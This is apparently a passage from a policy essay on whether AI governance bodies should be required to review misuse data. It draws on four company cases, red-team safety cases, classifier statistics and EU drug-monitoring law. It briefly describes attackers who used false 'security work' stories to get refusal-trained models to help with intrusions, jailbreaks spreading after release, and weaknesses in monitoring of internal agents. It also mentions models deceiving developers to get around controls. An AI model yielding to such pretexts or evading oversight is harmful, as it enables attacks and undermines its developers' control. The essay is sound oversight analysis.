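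Google disabled the hacker's accounts and other assets. It also said that Google DeepMind had used the findings to strengthen the classifiers and the model. Of the four cases, this one has the clearest public description of evidence passing from a company's investigators to its developers. Google did not say whether the findings also reached the "governance function" that approves its releases.

The framework then in force gave the investigators no particular reason to tell that body. Google DeepMind had not announced that any Gemini model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, so there may have been no safety case to revise in light of the finding.

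Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, published later the same month, left out the contest case. The omission is defensible in a judgment of the model's abilities, because the case shows that a false story could get Gemini to use abilities it already had. That is stronger evidence about its safeguards than about how close a model was to the critical level. The case would have been more relevant to a judgment of residual risk, which matters mainly for models near a threshold.

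The hacker also presented real intrusions as legitimate security work, as the attackers in the espionage campaign did, and in both cases a model trained to refuse attacks helped with them. Together, the cases suggest a broader problem, that a model usually can't verify who is asking or why. Someone who knew of only one case might regard it as a clever trick and be satisfied with a fix. A governance body would be well placed to notice the broader problem if it received findings from other companies as well as its own. Google and Anthropic published their findings within the same month, so the information was available.

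### What the cases have in common, and what they can prove

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed? | Threat Intelligence team | Automated systems, then reviewers | The public and possibly staff | Threat Intelligence Group |
| Who else is known to have heard? | Victims, authorities and industry partners | About a dozen staff, and leadership by some accounts | Musk and several regulators | Google DeepMind |
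| Did the governance body consider it? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| What changed? | Cyber classifiers and detection | Criteria for police referrals | Limits on editing images | Classifiers and the model |
| Where did the company announce this? | Threat-intelligence report | Letter to ministers | Posts on X | Threat-intelligence report |

The companies announced all of these changes outside their frameworks and risk assessments. No company is known to have changed a capability threshold or a formal estimate of residual risk because of its case. At Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, this is most likely because none of the three had a rating for the kind of harm involved. Better reporting to the governance body would not fix that by itself. The body would also need permission to look beyond its usual categories, or a way to recognize when a small case reveals a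 weakness in a safeguard it relies on.

Four cases can't establish how often this happens. All are prominent, all come from companies that disclosed something or could not avoid publicity, and none comes from Meta. If an investigator quietly sent a finding to a safety committee and it led to a better decision, the public would probably never learn of it. Less serious cases might also follow different routes from those that end in a mass shooting or a diplomatic accusation.

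No company mentioned its governance body, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that the bodies don't consider such cases. If they considered every serious case but companies disclosed this only one time in ten, and each disclosure were independent, all four companies would still fail to mention it about 66% of the time. The four omissions would then raise the odds that the bodies never consider these cases, rather than always do, by a factor of only about 1.5. If companies disclosed it half the time, the factor would be 16. Nobody outside the companies knows the true rate.

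The cases show that a company can find serious misuse, respond to it and explain itself publicly without giving outsiders any way to tell whether its governance body considered the evidence. This happened at four companies with quite different rules. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may eventually reveal more than further voluntary disclosures would, because a court can order OpenAI to produce records of who knew about the account and what they decided.

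## Should governance bodies be required to consider misuse data?

The argument for a duty has four premises:

1. Tests before release show only the minimum that users can get out of a model.
2. Misuse data is direct evidence of whether safeguards hold.
3. People who may ignore evidence will sometimes do so under commercial pressure.
4. Outsiders cannot check how a company uses its discretion.

If these four claims are true, letting a governance body choose whether to look at misuse data is risky, and a rule should require it to look. All four need some qualification, but together they make a good case for such a rule. Designing the rule is harder, because a committee can read only a tiny fraction of the data.

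### What tests can and cannot show

A tester who gets a model to complete a dangerous task has shown that the model can do it, but one who fails may simply have used the wrong method. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites the safety group Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail a task without tools but succeed once testers give them better software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, says that testers can always find some way to improve a model's performance, so they have no clear point at which to stop. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends treating test results as lower bounds, as OpenAI already does.

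The main objection is that tests can also exaggerate a model's abilities, because the model may have seen the answers during training or the test may be much tidier than the real task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such flaws create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a hidden dangerous ability.

This correction is fair, because a successful test shows what a model can do under test conditions, and the harm it causes elsewhere could be smaller. But if tests can overstate harm as well as understate it, a company has more reason to compare their results with what happens in use. The comparison could also favor the company. If investigators found that people with real access to a model gained much less from it than the tests had suggested, the company might reasonably relax a safeguard that was blocking legitimate researchers.

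### Could a red team replace misuse data?

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains that safeguards can weaken after release because many more people can attack them and anyone who finds a jailbreak can share it. But it also suggests that a company could track this weakening without studying its own users.

Their hypothetical developer pays a red team to keep attacking the safeguards for as long as the model is in use. The team also looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. The developer measures how long each member takes to get harmful requests answered, then uses the results to estimate the annual risk:

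> risk = expected attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

Attackers' chance of success depends on how long they persist and how much of that time the safeguards take up. To find its model's contribution to the risk, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

A red team knows how hard it tried, so its failure to find a jailbreak means more than a clean misuse record does.

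However, the estimate depends on assumptions that the red team can't test by itself. Experts have to guess how many people will attempt an attack. The test requests must resemble what real attackers ask, and the red team must be more skilled than a typical novice. The developer also has to estimate how long a banned user takes to regain access. The second ChatGPT account in the Tumbler Ridge case is a small piece of evidence on that last point. A single confirmed case can disprove an assumption, although many months without one don't prove it true. Because red-teaming and misuse data provide different evidence, a duty should cover both.

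### Pressure, discretion and what outsiders can check

In other high-risk industries, companies often separate the people who assess risk from those who make decisions, partly so that commercial pressure does not override safety. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most did not document such a separation. Model Republic's newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that safety commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model.

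One of its examples is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior at this rating and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any breach, called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said these safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). At most, the episode shows that a developer may interpret an unclear rule in its own favor, not that a governance body ignored misuse data. There is little direct evidence for the third premise.

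A duty also leaves the commercial pressure in place, and committee members who want to launch a model can still find reasons to dismiss a worrying file. But they would have to give those reasons, which someone could later compare with what happened, and they could not claim that nobody had told them. A permission to consider the data provides neither of these modest benefits.

The same dispute shows why discretion is hard to check. OpenAI said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but also that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Outsiders therefore had to trust a judgment they could not examine. They were in a similar position after the Hugging Face breach. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI could only ask, in Fortune (2026), whether OpenAI disputed that its model had met the "Critical" definition.

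If the committee meets in private, a duty to consider misuse data helps with this problem only when the committee keeps a record that someone can inspect. Such inspections may become more common. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. But if a framework only permits a committee to consider the evidence, the auditor has nothing to check. The fourth premise therefore supports a duty to keep records as well as a duty to consider the evidence.

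### What 100 million conversations would produce

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a model, and 10 of these are dangerous. A classifier catches 99% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- Dangerous conversations flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Harmless conversations flagged: 99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000
- Share of flags that are real: 9.9 ÷ 100,010 ≈ 1 in 10,000

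The classifier makes few mistakes, but dangerous conversations are so rare that almost all of its flags are false alarms. At three minutes per flag, reading them all would take one reviewer 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A committee of senior staff can't do that, so it can only receive summaries.

A person or a program therefore has to decide what goes into the summary. When Anthropic searched its contractors' conversations, for example, it began with 133 million exchanges, and its staff read 92 transcripts.

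The choice of filter can matter more than anything the committee does later. Suppose a second filter removes 99% of the false alarms but also discards half of the dangerous conversations. About 1,000 false alarms and 5 real cases would remain, which reviewers could easily manage. They could then honestly report five confirmed cases, and the committee would not know that the filter had discarded the other five. This worry is realistic because Anthropic's own filters for internal use twice discarded most of the genuine problems.

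Checking a random sample of the discarded flags would not help much, because a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including one of the five missing cases. Planting known dangerous conversations in the data and counting how many each filter keeps would be more effective.

A duty to consider misuse data must specify who summarizes the data for the committee and by what rule. The rule should say which confirmed cases the committee has to see individually, which statistics it gets every time, and how the filters performed on planted cases. Without such a rule, the choice of what to consider passes from the committee to whoever writes the summary.

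The rule also needs to cover unexpected kinds of misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A summary that counts cases only under existing categories would omit new kinds of misuse, which may be what the committee most needs to hear about. Counting individual conversations would also miss attacks spread over many requests, like the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted.

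### What a duty would cost

Companies will probably worry most about the legal exposure that a requirement would create. In discussing a different proposal, to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies, Charnock and colleagues note that developers may fear the discovery of improprieties that create legal or reputational risks. A lawyer for someone harmed by a jailbreak in May would want minutes showing that a committee discussed it in March. The committee might therefore keep its minutes vague.

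The paper recommends agreeing in advance on how to publish findings, redact sensitive details and handle demands from courts. This would not remove the legal exposure, but much of it already exists because a court can demand the investigators' files. A good record also helps a company that made a reasonable decision prove it later.

A duty to consider misuse data could also discourage companies from looking for misuse. Arnold and Llerena's objection to reporting rules applies here, since a company that must consider every finding can reduce its work by investigating less. The duty therefore needs to be paired with a minimum standard of monitoring. Companies could also respond by using weaker verbs in their frameworks, if the law lets them.

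A requirement could also lead to box-ticking. A committee might receive a long summary every quarter, note it in the minutes and move on. Anthropic made a related complaint when it abandoned its "overly rigid" lists of required controls, and Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain. A rule could reduce the problem by requiring the committee to state a conclusion, for example whether its last estimate of residual risk still holds, and why.

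A duty to send misuse reports to a committee adds little intrusion on privacy, because the committee mostly needs figures and anonymous case descriptions. Requiring more monitoring would intrude much more, since software and staff would examine more private conversations, nearly all of them innocent.

Delay in emergencies is the easiest drawback to avoid, because staff could still cut off access before the committee considers the case.

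### How drug law answers the five questions

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When the European Union revised its rules on monitoring medicines in 2010, it explained that a medicine's full safety profile can be known only after it is on the market. The main rules, in *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), give firm answers to the five questions about a route.

| Question | Answer in EU drug law |
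|---|---|
| Who must send? | The company that holds the marketing authorization |
| What must they send? | Reports of suspected adverse reactions, and periodic safety reports |
| Who must receive it? | A European database for reactions, and the European Medicines Agency for periodic reports, which it shares with national authorities and expert committees |
| When? | Within 15 days for serious reactions and 90 days for others, with periodic reports on a set timetable |
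| What must the recipient do? | Assess whether the risks have changed, then maintain, vary, suspend or revoke the authorization |

A medicine's authorization normally sets the timetable for its periodic reports. For some older medicines without a set timetable, reports are due by default every six months for the first two years on the market, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that. Besides summaries, the reports contain a scientific evaluation of the medicine's risks and benefits based on all available data, and an estimate of how many people have taken it.

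Each company must also have a qualified person permanently in charge of its monitoring system, and must give that person's name to the authorities. The company must audit the system regularly and correct any faults it finds. A master file describes the system, and the European Union (2012) requires it to be detailed enough for authorities to check compliance. If an AI developer had a similar arrangement, outsiders would know who was responsible for the summaries and could examine the rule for writing them.

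Several clauses also address the drawbacks of a duty to consider reports. Companies must not refuse to consider reports from patients and health professionals. In an emergency, a national authority can suspend a medicine first and explain its reasons by the next working day. Authorities must remove personal information from public announcements about safety unless publishing it is necessary to protect public health.

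*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this kind of surveillance is the right model for monitoring the capabilities of AI systems in use. One reason is that a regulator runs the reporting system, so a company that would prefer not to know about a problem can't easily suppress it. Another is that drug monitoring, like AI monitoring, has to pick out a few severe events from many minor ones.

The analogy with reporting drug side effects is weaker for misuse. Patients usually want to report a side effect, whereas attackers hide what they are doing, and their victims may never learn that a model was involved. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, but a drug's side effects don't change in response to a warning label. Developers replace models within months, while a drug stays the same for years, so even a six-monthly report could describe a model that has already been replaced.

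The most important difference is that under drug law a public authority receives the evidence and decides whether to take a medicine off the market. The company must "evaluate all information scientifically", but the directive doesn't say which of the company's committees must do so. The directive is a good model for who should send evidence and when, but it gives little guidance on how evidence should reach a company's own governance body.

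The EU is also reforming its drug law. The reform takes effect on 23 December 2026, but most of its provisions will not apply until December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

### Proposals for binding reviews

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would require companies to respond to evidence that emerges after release. They differ in what triggers the requirement and who has to respond.

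Clymer and colleagues use an estimate of risk as the trigger. The developer evaluates its safeguards continuously and must "correct dangerous deployments within one month" if an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed a set threshold, either by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access. They call the one-month limit arbitrary. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is fast enough. A month would be much too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days. The rule applies to "the developer", so a company adopting it would still have to decide which person or committee makes the judgment.

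Stelling and colleagues focus on the discovery of new kinds of risk. One of their criteria is whether a company incorporates risks discovered after release into its risk models, and ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on it. They calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% on governance, where the median is 20%. This suggests that stronger rules are feasible, although the scores measure what companies have written rather than what they do.

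Charnock and colleagues come closest to proposing a full duty to consider misuse data. They want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies continuously, with access similar to employees', and to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Serious incidents would prompt targeted investigations. At each company, a senior employee responsible for safety would be "formally accountable for reviewing the findings" and for overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would then publish its plan for adopting the recommendations.

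This proposal has had some small trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators.

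The paper covers how companies use AI internally, so its recommendations don't require anyone to review misuse by customers. But they would be easy to apply to customer misuse, because the evaluators would check whether monitoring systems reliably flag harmful behavior and whether staff properly escalate the flags. These are also the weak points in the example of 100 million conversations.

Other proposals would send information to governments. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a legal duty to report incidents after release, and would involve a government agency in changing a developer's safety procedures. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose criteria for when a national authority should bring in other countries.

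In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to report certain incidents to the federal government within 72 hours. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of its four triggers require no actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, and loss of control over a model. This would fix one weakness of California's law, which usually requires actual harm. But none of the three covers a customer who gets past a model's safeguards, so they would still not make the pathogen case from the earlier sections reportable.
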